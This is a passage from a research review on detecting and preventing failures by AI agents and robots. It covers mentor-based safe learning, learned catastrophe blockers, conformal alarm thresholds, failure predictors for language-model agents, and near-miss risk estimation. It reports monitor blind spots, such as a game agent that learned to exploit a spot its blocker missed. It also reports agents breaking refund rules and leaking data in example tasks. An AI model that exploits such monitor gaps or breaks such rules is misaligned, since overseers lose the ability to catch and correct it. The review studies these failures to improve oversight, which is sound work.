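That proof relies on mentors whose policies can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues show that regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question both go to zero as T grows, if the mentor's policy comes from a collection that the agent knows and that has finite VC dimension. This result also requires that the situations aren't too concentrated. If an adversary picks the situations, they instead assume that the collection has finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, and get the same result.

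In this method, the agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. In the remaining rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks up the action it proposes. It then finds the past situations in which it asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor took that same action, and measures how far the current situation is from the nearest of them. If the distance is too large, it asks the mentor; otherwise it takes the proposed action.

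The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the distance check limits the harm each time it does. Both are needed, because a single mistake can be fatal and many small risks add up. The agent also asks for help before it acts, so if the next action is the dangerous one, help arrives before catastrophe becomes unavoidable.

An agent usually has to achieve something besides avoiding disaster, and its actions change which situations it meets later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions whose results are unknown. One leads permanently to high rewards and the other to low rewards, and an agent that can learn only by trying can't tell which is which before it chooses. Some earlier theories counted an agent as successful even after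 the wrong choice, because it then did as well as possible from there. The paper instead compares the agent's rewards with those of a mentor who starts in the same place and makes their own choices.

With the same kinds of assumptions as before, the average gap between the two and the share of rounds with questions both go to zero, even if there are infinitely many situations and nobody resets the agent. The proof applies local generalisation to what happens next. If copying the mentor from a similar situation leads to nearly the same range of next situations, the agent's path stays close to one the mentor might have taken.

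### Two nearly identical situations

Local generalisation is easiest to doubt where a tiny difference changes the danger. The 2025 paper considers a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If a doctor would leave the smaller spot alone, but leaving the larger one alone adds 20 percentage points to the risk of disaster, L must be at least 2 per millimetre. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, no value of L is large enough, because two spots on either side of 3 mm can be arbitrarily close in size.

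Plaut and colleagues reply that size in millimetres is then the wrong way to describe the spots. A better description would place them far apart, because they differ in the way that matters. The agent doesn't have to construct this description, but it must measure distances in it.

This reply preserves the theorem, but makes it depend on finding a suitable distance measure. For a software agent, the commands to delete a test database and a live one may differ by a few characters. A distance based on the text would treat them as nearly the same, so permission for the first would extend to the second. A distance that accounted for whether customers depend on the data would separate them, but its designer would already have to know that this mattered. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the equivalent of a perfect OOD detector, which nobody has. They can't drop the assumption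 either, because without it every departure from the mentor's action might be fatal, and they prove that avoiding catastrophe is then impossible even for a collection of policies with a finite VC dimension.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested the general idea in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the mentor was a second agent trained on such levels.

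Asking for help always beat not asking. But an agent that asked when it was unsure what to do next did significantly worse than one that asked equally often at random. The unsure agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Using an anomaly detector on the agent's internal features to decide when to ask only matched asking at random.

To test whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two triggers on the test levels themselves, which a real monitor could not do. Both did far better than making requests at random. The trigger given the game's images made requests in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and none when it was absent. The other, given only the agent's internal features, made requests more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since running right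 had always been enough, so no distance computed from those features could have shown that the coin was in an unusual place. Missing a coin is not a catastrophe, and this was one game and one training method, but the network that couldn't tell dogs from cats failed for much the same reason.

### What remains open for real agents

The guarantees also tighten very slowly. In the 2025 result, the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of quantities that describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds with one quantity and about four million times as many with ten. Actual agents might need fewer questions than the bound allows, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would help.

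The theorems also assume that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation. This assumption fails when an agent mistakes a live database for a test one, and the agent then has no reason to ask.

Finally, regret measures safety relative to the mentor. If the mentor's actions carry a one-in-a-thousand risk each round, an agent that copies them perfectly has zero regret and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The mentor in these models also follows a fixed policy, so their answers are as good after a thousand questions as after the first. Anthropic's testers, however, rejected fewer dangerous commands after approving dozens of harmless ones. Asking a human mentor more questions may therefore make the answers less safe, which the theorems do not account for.

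## Do danger predictors trained on known failures recognise new ones?

Human mentors tire of answering questions, so researchers have trained programs to do this job instead. These programs learn from recorded failures, or from a person's judgement of what would have been a failure, and then warn of similar dangers or block them.

### Learned blockers in games, 2017 to 2020

The first experiments used game-playing agents much simpler than today's. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) defined one outcome in each of three Atari video games as a catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours of an agent's training, a person watched every frame and blocked any action about to cause that outcome. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the agent from then on.

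In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, whereas agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the blocker cut the death rate from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

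An earlier Road Runner blocker worked for about 16 million frames, until the agent discovered that it could score more points by waiting in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it. The blocker failed there, presumably because that position looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. An agent that learns by trial and error repeats whatever earns points, so it tends to find the situations its blocker misses. Correcting mistakes in the training labels and retraining the blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. These tests mostly used new instances of a known kind of failure. The death in the corner, which the blocker missed, comes closest to a new kind.

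Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time a blocker needs:

time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

The examples that a blocker needs take longer to collect from a safer agent. In Pong, collecting 120 examples took about four and a half hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per example. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples from it would have taken 110 days.

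In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested agents in environments they had not trained in. The first was a five-by-five grid with one lava square. A standard agent still stepped into the lava on new grids after training on 1,000 others. Adding a blocker trained on the agent's past mistakes significantly reduced these catastrophes, as did averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the blocker left more new grids unsolved than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker raised too many false alarms.

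The second place was a simplified version of CoinRun, the game that Trinh and colleagues later used, with lava as the only hazard. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and tested them on 1,000 new ones. Combining the five agents' choices did not significantly reduce the number of falls into lava. But their disagreement still helped to predict a fall. The alarm score was

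U = a·μ + b·σ

where μ is the average of the five agents' estimates of their future reward, σ is the standard deviation of those estimates, and a and b are weights. For agents trained on 10 levels, including σ improved predictions of a fall in the next step. It helped less when the prediction covered the next ten steps, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

On the grid, an agent can avoid the lava until its last move. In CoinRun, it jumps several steps before landing in the lava and can't change course in the air. An alarm one step before the fall therefore usually comes too late to prevent it. Predictions worked best at this range, where they were least useful. Both tests used a known danger in new layouts.

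In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) changed the machine instead of the layout. They trained a catastrophe predictor on many simulated versions of a task and tested it on versions outside that range. Before each move, the agent compared possible plans by their expected reward minus a penalty for the predicted chance of catastrophe. After training on cars between 0.05 and 0.1 units wide, it drove one 0.2 units wide around a corner. It hit the edge of the road much less often than agents trained by other methods, nearly all of which hit it on almost every attempt. In a pole-balancing task, the agents trained with poles 0.4 to 0.8 units long. With poles of 1.5 units or more, nearly every method failed on every attempt, although the cautious agent kept the pole up for longer. These too were known kinds of failure,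 and the predictor helped less as the machine became less like those in training.

### Reading failure from a robot's internal activity

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of failure in the internal activity of such models. At each step, their detector feeds the numbers from the model's last layer into a small network, which produces a failure score. They trained this network on runs labelled as successes or failures, without marking when anything went wrong.

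They also left some tasks out of the training data, including 3 of the 13 they tested on a real robot arm. OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST in the table are vision-language-action models.

| Model and setting | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π0, simulated | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| π0 (a reproduction), second simulator | 0.90 | 0.85 |
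| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The detector's performance on held-out tasks dropped little in simulation but a lot on the real arm. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks, which ranged from closing a door to unfolding a cloth, were so varied that their failures had less in common. In the simulator, π0-FAST mostly failed in one way, with unstable movements that took the arm out of the camera's view. The study held out tasks but not kinds of failure, and a robot can freeze or miss a grasp in any task, so the study tested whether a detector recognises familiar kinds of failure in unfamiliar tasks.

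One of the simulators stops a run when the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue until time is up, so a detector could get a perfect score just by counting steps. Gu and colleagues avoided this by scoring all runs of a task only up to the length of the shortest. They also compared the timing of the alarms with when a person watching the video would have stepped in. For π0-FAST in simulation, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after only one step. The robot had barely moved by then, so those alarms must reflect the task and the starting scene. They could help an operator decide whether to let the robot start, but they don't show that anything has begun to go wrong.

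### A threshold with a guarantee

Gu and colleagues used conformal prediction to turn scores into alarms. This method sets a threshold from successful runs alone. Suppose an engineer records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the second-highest of these scores. If a twentieth successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10%.

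Robot detectors use a version in which the threshold changes during the run:

threshold at time t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful runs at time t, and h_t is a margin. The operator chooses a probability α, and the method makes the margin wide enough that a new successful run has at most that probability of ever crossing the threshold.

This guarantee requires no examples of failure, which makes it attractive for failures nobody has seen. But it covers only false alarms, so a detector can satisfy it and still miss every failure. Guaranteeing a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. With n successful runs, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so the rate of 9 in a million from the earlier base-rate example would require about 111,000 successful runs.

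The guarantee also depends on the new run coming from the same source as the recorded ones. Suppose the highest scores of successful runs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.9. If dimmer lighting adds 0.3 to every score, 40% of successful runs will cross the threshold instead of 10%. Nobody could detect this change from the recorded runs alone. When Gu and colleagues set thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to held-out ones, the false-alarm rate exceeded α in three of five comparisons.

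### Detectors trained without failures

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, 2025) trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful demonstrations, so every kind of failure was new to it, though the failures were ordinary ones, such as dropped objects and badly folded towels. Their best-performing failure score uses a network that learns to convert observations from successful runs into standard random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up far from the centre of that noise, and the score is the squared distance from the centre.

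Xu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, and guessing gives 50%. The reported figures average the best of several scores in each setting, but an operator couldn't know in advance which score would be best.

The researchers also tested real robots in conditions where the guarantee no longer holds. In one test, they crumpled the towel the robot had to fold and put a blue spatula beside it. In another, they gave the robot a green towel to wipe up a spill, after training it with white and grey ones. Most detectors did worse in the new conditions when their thresholds came from familiar ones, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has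 to collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the flagged successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures. Even so, an alarm that goes off on almost every run does little to help an operator predict whether the robot will complete its task.

Gu and colleagues tested the noise-based score on their held-out tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.71 in simulation and 0.52 on the real arm, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for their own detector. This doesn't show that failure examples help, because they had adapted the score so that both methods learned from failures. The escape-room test by Ma and colleagues is better evidence, since adding some labelled errors improved detection.

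### Changing what the robot sees

A detector trained on failures can also lose accuracy when only the scene changes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) took detectors like those of Gu and colleagues and tested them under changes such as clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. They then added runs with distracting objects and rephrased instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. On a real arm, this raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0, and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST. Flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73 with π0, which is still better than the improved detector, and 0.77 with π0-FAST.

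Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the added runs do not restore the conformal guarantee, and that the detector may still do badly under changes they did not anticipate. They tested familiar kinds of failure under new conditions and on some new tasks.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) altered only the image that OpenVLA received. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the model's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 simulated runs. Within the failed runs, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity distinguished the last 15 steps before failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972.

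That figure is weak evidence of prediction, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren describe the result as separating the steps in retrospect, not as predicting failures in independent runs. They also used rules of thumb to set the time of each failure, such as 25 steps with almost no progress, so an alarm just before the recorded failure may still have come too late for recovery.

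The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image was shifted, a disturbance it had not trained on. The failures themselves were again of known kinds. With unaltered images, the alarm went off an average of 3.32 times per run. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 unaltered runs failed, but an operator could hardly act on that many.

### Measuring the point of no return

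An alarm raised before the recorded end of a run may still come after the robot can no longer succeed. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured the robot's remaining chance of success with a simulator that can return to any saved moment. They ran OpenVLA on ten household tasks, with 50 starting positions per task. It succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 runs, and the rest timed out after 520 steps.

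For each failed test run, the researchers restored the simulator at a series of moments and ran four continuations from each, with some randomness in the robot's choices. They defined the point of no return as the earliest of these moments after which the success rate never rose above 10%, which with four continuations means that none succeeded.

Their predictor estimated the chance of failure from the model's internal activity, averaged over the last 40 steps. One version used the raw activity, and the other used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activity as 2,048 features, of which at most 64 are active at once. They tested both on 95 runs held out from training. These runs came from the same ten tasks as the training runs, so any failures in them were new instances of known kinds.

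Across all moments of the test runs, the version with features had an AUROC of 0.81. Late in a run this is easy, because nearly all the runs still going are failures. Before the point of no return, the AUROC was 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79), and 0.65 for raw activity (0.57 to 0.74). The researchers then raised an alarm whenever the estimated chance of failure stayed above a threshold for two checks in a row:

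| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median lead time of those alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The estimated chance of failure tends to climb gradually, so a stricter threshold gives fewer and later alarms. Even the strictest threshold stopped about one successful run in seven. There were only 44 successful test runs, so the true rate could be from about 6% to 27%. About half of all test runs failed. If only one run in 100 failed, and the other rates stayed the same, about 2% of the alarms at the strictest threshold would be timely warnings of a failure.

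Much of the predictor's score may also come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. Ranking all 500 runs only by their task's success rate gives an AUROC of about 0.70. The comparison with the predictor's 0.71 is inexact, because that score comes from a smaller set of runs matched by time. But the predictor should be compared with a rule this simple, as earthquake predictions were, and Rogers and colleagues did not test against it.

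Some results suggest that a warning sign develops during the run. The estimated chance of failure rose as the robot's measured chance of recovery fell. One feature was most active when the robot hovered almost motionless near the object it was supposed to pick up. Of the 30 runs in which this feature was strongest, 29 failed, and they came from four tasks. Sudden jumps in the estimated chance of failure were less useful, since 83% of them came after recovery had become unlikely.

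The point of no return is a rough estimate. If one of four continuations succeeds, the true chance of success could be anywhere from 5% to 70%. The time limit also affects the estimate, because continuations with fewer than 100 steps left almost never succeeded, whatever the robot was doing. Rogers and colleagues therefore based the AUROC of 0.71 on just 25 failures, leaving out those whose point of no return came very late or before the first restored moment.

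The method also measures only whether this particular model could still finish the task. When the model ran out of time to put the moka pots on the stove, a person could still have done it.

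## Can a language-model agent's failure be seen coming?

Much of the score of Rogers and colleagues' robot predictor may have come from recognising hard tasks. The same doubt applies to failure predictors for language-model agents, but researchers can test it in their case because they have tens of thousands of transcripts in which one agent attempts the same task several times. The transcripts include the agent's messages, its commands and the replies it received.

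### Learning from the final outcome

A transcript usually comes with a single label, which shows whether the run succeeded. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, use that label to train a monitor that judges unfinished runs. They cut each transcript after every step and label the part up to that point:

label after step t = 1 if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, otherwise 0

Here T is the length of the run and H is how many steps ahead the monitor should look. If a run fails after 20 steps and H is 3, the parts that end at steps 17 to 20 are labeled 1 and the earlier ones 0. If H is infinite, every part of a failed run is labeled 1. The labels don't show when the agent went wrong, so a failed 20-step run gets the same labels whether the decisive mistake came at step 5 or step 19.

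The monitor sorts each step into one of 16 or 32 types of event, which it learns during training. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the events so far, then updates the estimated risk. The researchers set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. They trained and tested monitors on about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Steps ahead | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of run left at alarm |
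|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 3 | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| WebArena | Any | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
| τ²-Bench | Any | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 3 | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| SkillsBench | Any | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 | 96% | 10% | 22% |
| TerminalBench | Any | 88% | 11% | 62% |

The last column gives the average lead time across all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero. Lead time is measured to the end of the run, so some of these alarms may have come after the point of no return.

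A monitor could do well on this test by learning which tasks and models usually fail, without recognising when a run is failing. Every task in the test data also appears in the training data, and the runs come from 39 language models of varying ability. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on unseen tasks and agents.

### Stated confidence and path switching

Researchers can also ask the agent how confident it is. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions from three research benchmarks. Two have questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, one in English and one in Chinese, and the third has expert-level exam questions. Each model attempted each question eight times and stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, at every step.

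At the end of a run, the models' stated confidence separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of four measures based on the probabilities of the model's words had an AUROC above 0.60. At 90% of the way through, all five were still below 0.70, and combining them didn't help. The models were also badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 77% halfway through, when only 31% of the runs succeeded.

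Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for the ambassador, then for the Nobel laureate, then for both together, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. It then opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rose to 85% and then 95%. An alarm at the fourth of its seven steps would have stopped a successful run, because the low confidence applied to searches that the agent was about to abandon.

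On the English web benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit switch of direction, and the average run contained 8.5. In the five steps before the last switch, confidence correlated only weakly with whether the final answer was correct (less than 0.15). Five steps after the switch, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions might cause both more switching and less informative confidence, so the researchers divided one model's runs by difficulty, and the pattern held in each group. However, steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when confidence is more informative anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the switching. A live monitor also can't identify the last switch when it happens, because the agent may switch again.

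The wording of the question could also explain why early confidence was a poor predictor. In the main experiment, the agent rated how likely its current step was to find useful information, not how likely it was to reach the right answer. But early confidence still predicted poorly when the researchers asked one model about its final answer in two different ways.

Early confidence predicted outcomes better in command-line tasks, where the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. These agents switched direction less often, perhaps because their commands change files and an abandoned attempt leaves traces. An outside observer may also predict failure better than the agent does. On the English web benchmark, a second model that checked for signs such as repeated failed searches scored 0.68 halfway through, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence.

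### Hard tasks and failing runs

All of these scores compare runs on different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows what such comparisons can hide, using two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second only once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9.

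Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones gives 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 of them correctly, because the failed run is from the hard task and the successful one is from the easy task. It ranks one pair incorrectly, because the tasks are reversed. In the other 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and have tied scores, so these pairs each count as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, although it is only 0.50 within each task.

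In general, if w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same model, then

overall AUROC = w · (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) · (AUROC across tasks)

In the example w is 18%, but in the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied it was below 0.07%. At that level, improving from random to perfect ranking within tasks would raise the overall AUROC by less than 0.0004. The overall AUROC therefore can't show whether a monitor distinguishes a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, which it must do to decide whether to interrupt a run.

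The researchers measured both figures on about 80,000 programming runs by three Llama 3 models:

| Predictor | Overall AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Past failure rate only, ignoring the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Transcript, first 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Transcript, first 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Transcript, first 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Transcript, first 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |

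The signal within tasks grows as a run goes on. It also rose from 0.51 to 0.60 in a fixed group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, so the growth isn't just due to short runs dropping out.

Other early monitors did no better. The researchers rebuilt Automata, a published monitor, and matched its reported overall AUROC of about 0.80 on complete transcripts, but after one turn its AUROC within tasks was 0.51. EarlyEval, another published monitor, scored between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step on the runs of a stronger coding model. Classifiers using the internal activity of two other models averaged about 0.51 over the first ten turns. Overall, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe the signal as weak and say these results don't prove that there is none.

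Failures were easier to predict in weaker agents. After ten turns, the AUROC within tasks was 0.64 for the smallest Llama model and 0.57 for the largest. In a comparison of 17 models, it was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Those figures are rough because the comparison had only 1,000 pairs of runs split among the 17 models, and the models also differ in more than ability. But if the trend is real, a monitor tested on a weak agent will probably do worse on a strong one.

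Many studies also inflate their scores by testing a monitor after a fixed fraction of the run, a point nobody can identify until the run is over. Automata had an AUROC of 0.63 a quarter of the way through, but 0.57 at a fixed turn, based on about as much of the run. The scores differ because a fractional checkpoint depends on the run's length, which helps to predict the outcome. The halfway scores for stated confidence use the same kind of checkpoint, so they may also be too high.

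### How good a monitor must be to stop runs early

Stopping a failing run frees tokens, the units of text that language models process, for other tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested when this helps by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. They simulated monitors of known accuracy that could stop a run after five turns, and counted how many of 250 tasks the agent solved. A monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to increase that number at a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 at 5 million. On another data set, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens.

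The requirement is so high because wrongly stopping a successful run loses a solved task, while correctly stopping a failing one saves only the tokens it had left to use. This requirement is the break-even point for saving computing, and it would be lower if each failure also destroyed something valuable.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, reached similar conclusions from 147,002 programming runs, though the two studies share an author and one large data set. They trained a small language model on pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task, so that it couldn't do well just by recognising hard tasks. Once a run reached 20,000 tokens, the model read the task description and the most recent messages, up to 4,096 tokens. It scored 0.50 within tasks (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51), no better than chance. By then, 88% of the agents had run a test and a third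 had edited code, so there was plenty of activity to judge.

Failed and successful runs on the same task did eventually diverge. At the end of the run, the share of the necessary code changes that the agent had attempted separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.62. But calculating that share requires the correct solution, which a live monitor doesn't have.

### Evidence for useful warnings

The best evidence that early stopping can work comes from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Its monitor, FailFast, reads the task description and the agent's last eight steps, and raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. The researchers trained it on runs of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, using final outcomes, how many of the required tests the unfinished code already passed, and pairs of attempts at the same task. They then used it on four models attempting 100 new programming tasks.

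With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of all tokens. The table compares it with a rule that uses only the number of steps taken so far:

| Model | Hit rate, FailFast | Hit rate, step count | Tokens saved, FailFast | Tokens saved, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 35% | 15.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31% | 20% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 27% | 21% | 14.6% | 10.0% |
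| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% | 18% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

Counting steps alone gives more than half the savings, because failing runs tend to be long. But the recent steps also add information. Without them, the hit rate for Qwen3.6-27B fell from 31% to 23%.

These results are compatible with near-chance scores early in a run, because FailFast waits until later, when the signal is stronger. Wang and colleagues don't report how well FailFast ranks attempts at the same task, so part of its success may come from recognising hard tasks. They also measured tokens saved, while accepting the loss of about one successful run in 20, whereas the replay experiments measured tasks solved.

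In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a much earlier signal. They had agents answer questions by searching an encyclopedia, and in some runs they replaced the search results with misleading text. A simple classifier predicted failure from the first search alone, using features such as how many words the question and the result shared. Its AUROC was 0.80 for one model and 0.85 for another. When the researchers excluded the most obviously wrong results, leaving only genuine results and plausible misleading ones, the AUROC was still about 0.75.

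The classifier may mostly have been detecting the tampering. The first model gave exactly the right answer in 34% of runs with genuine results, 7% with plausible but wrong ones and 2% with shuffled text. At these rates, a predictor given only the kind of result the agent had received would score about 0.79, or 0.71 without the shuffled text. Detecting tampering is still useful, because bad information from a tool causes failures and is visible before the agent acts on it. Such information does not always lead to failure, though, since the agent recovered most of its accuracy when genuine results followed a misleading first one.

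### Harm on the way to success

Even a perfect predictor of task failure would miss harm done during successful runs. Huang and colleagues checked 359 customer-service runs against five rules of an online shop, such as sending refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. The agent broke at least one rule in 19 of the 94 failed runs and 21 of the 265 successful ones. In five of those 21, the shop's software never rejected the action.

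The gap is wider in the simulated household tasks in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Without a guardrail, an agent running GPT-5.6-Terra completed 97.5% of the tasks, but the researchers could confirm only 27.5% of runs as both successful and safe. These figures show how little task success can reveal about safety, although breaking a safety rule in a simulated kitchen isn't a catastrophe.

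Several studies from 2026 try to predict the harmful action itself. *DreamGuard* (2026) defines the target as the first step whose proposed action would cause a concrete hazard if the agent carried it out. A monitor has to block or pause the agent at that step without stopping harmless runs.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) tries to predict violations several steps further ahead. In its main example, an agent must summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. Looking up customer records is reasonable, but looking up more and more of them and then sending a message outside the company is a data leak. The method treats a run as an absorbing Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities and can never leave the state that represents a violation. Suppose an agent that holds private data has a 5% chance of leaking it at each step and a 10% chance of finishing safely. The chance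 of a leak within three steps is 0.05 × (1 + 0.85 + 0.85²), or about 13%, and the chance of a leak at any point is 0.05/0.15, or about 33%. To use such a model, someone must decide what counts as a violation and estimate how often each state leads to one, which is difficult for a kind of harm that has never occurred.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict an unethical act from only the harmless-looking steps before it. For example, an agent handling university admissions publishes criteria, adjusts their weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors, in preparation for favouring chosen candidates. People scored an F1 of 0.91, and Gemma3-27B, a general language model, scored 0.84. Three guardrail models designed to detect unsafe content scored only 0.18 to 0.26, below the 0.67 that flagging every case would score.

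A language model wrote these cases, and half of them end in an unethical act, so real runs could be much harder to judge. If the human score of 0.91 reflects equal precision and hit rate, people wrongly flagged about 9% of the cases without an unethical act. At those rates, if one run in 1,000 were unethical, only about 1% of flagged runs would be unethical.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well seven models could forecast risky actions in recorded runs, up to six actions ahead in office-type work and three in household tasks. As in the lake study, overall accuracy could be high even when a model missed many risky actions. Forecasts became much less reliable the further ahead the action was, and giving them more influence over the agent's decisions did not consistently make the agent safer.

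Predictors of harm may also be responding to the task an agent was given rather than to what it does during the run. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity and can score a run in progress. In one case, a patient asked an agent to optimise the settings of a brain implant, and the score crossed the alarm threshold at the request, before the agent had done anything. A warning this early depends on the request being visibly dangerous, whereas the PocketOS agent was doing a routine task in a test environment.

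## Can near misses reveal the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened?

Most accidents happen only when several things go wrong. Even if a catastrophe has never happened, the first few of those things may have gone wrong many times. Nuclear regulators use such near misses to estimate how close reactors have come to an accident.

### From near misses to probabilities

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. Its staff search operating records for events that could have severely damaged a reactor's core if more equipment had failed. For each event, they map the failures that occurred onto a model of possible accident sequences and use it to calculate a conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given those failures (NRC, 1999). The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in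 a million.

Most events reported at nuclear plants don't come close to catastrophe. In 2024, U.S. plants filed 165 event reports, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* covers 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. The probability of core damage exceeded one in a million for 262 of them, one in 1,000 for 26 and one in 10 for three. If every event had the lowest probability in its range, those three would account for about 84% of the sum of the probabilities.

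The same method works for an agent. Suppose an agent tries to delete a live database by mistake in one run in 1,000. A monitor misses one such attempt in 10, and the backup turns out to be unusable one time in 100. If these failures are unrelated, the chance that a run destroys the data for good is

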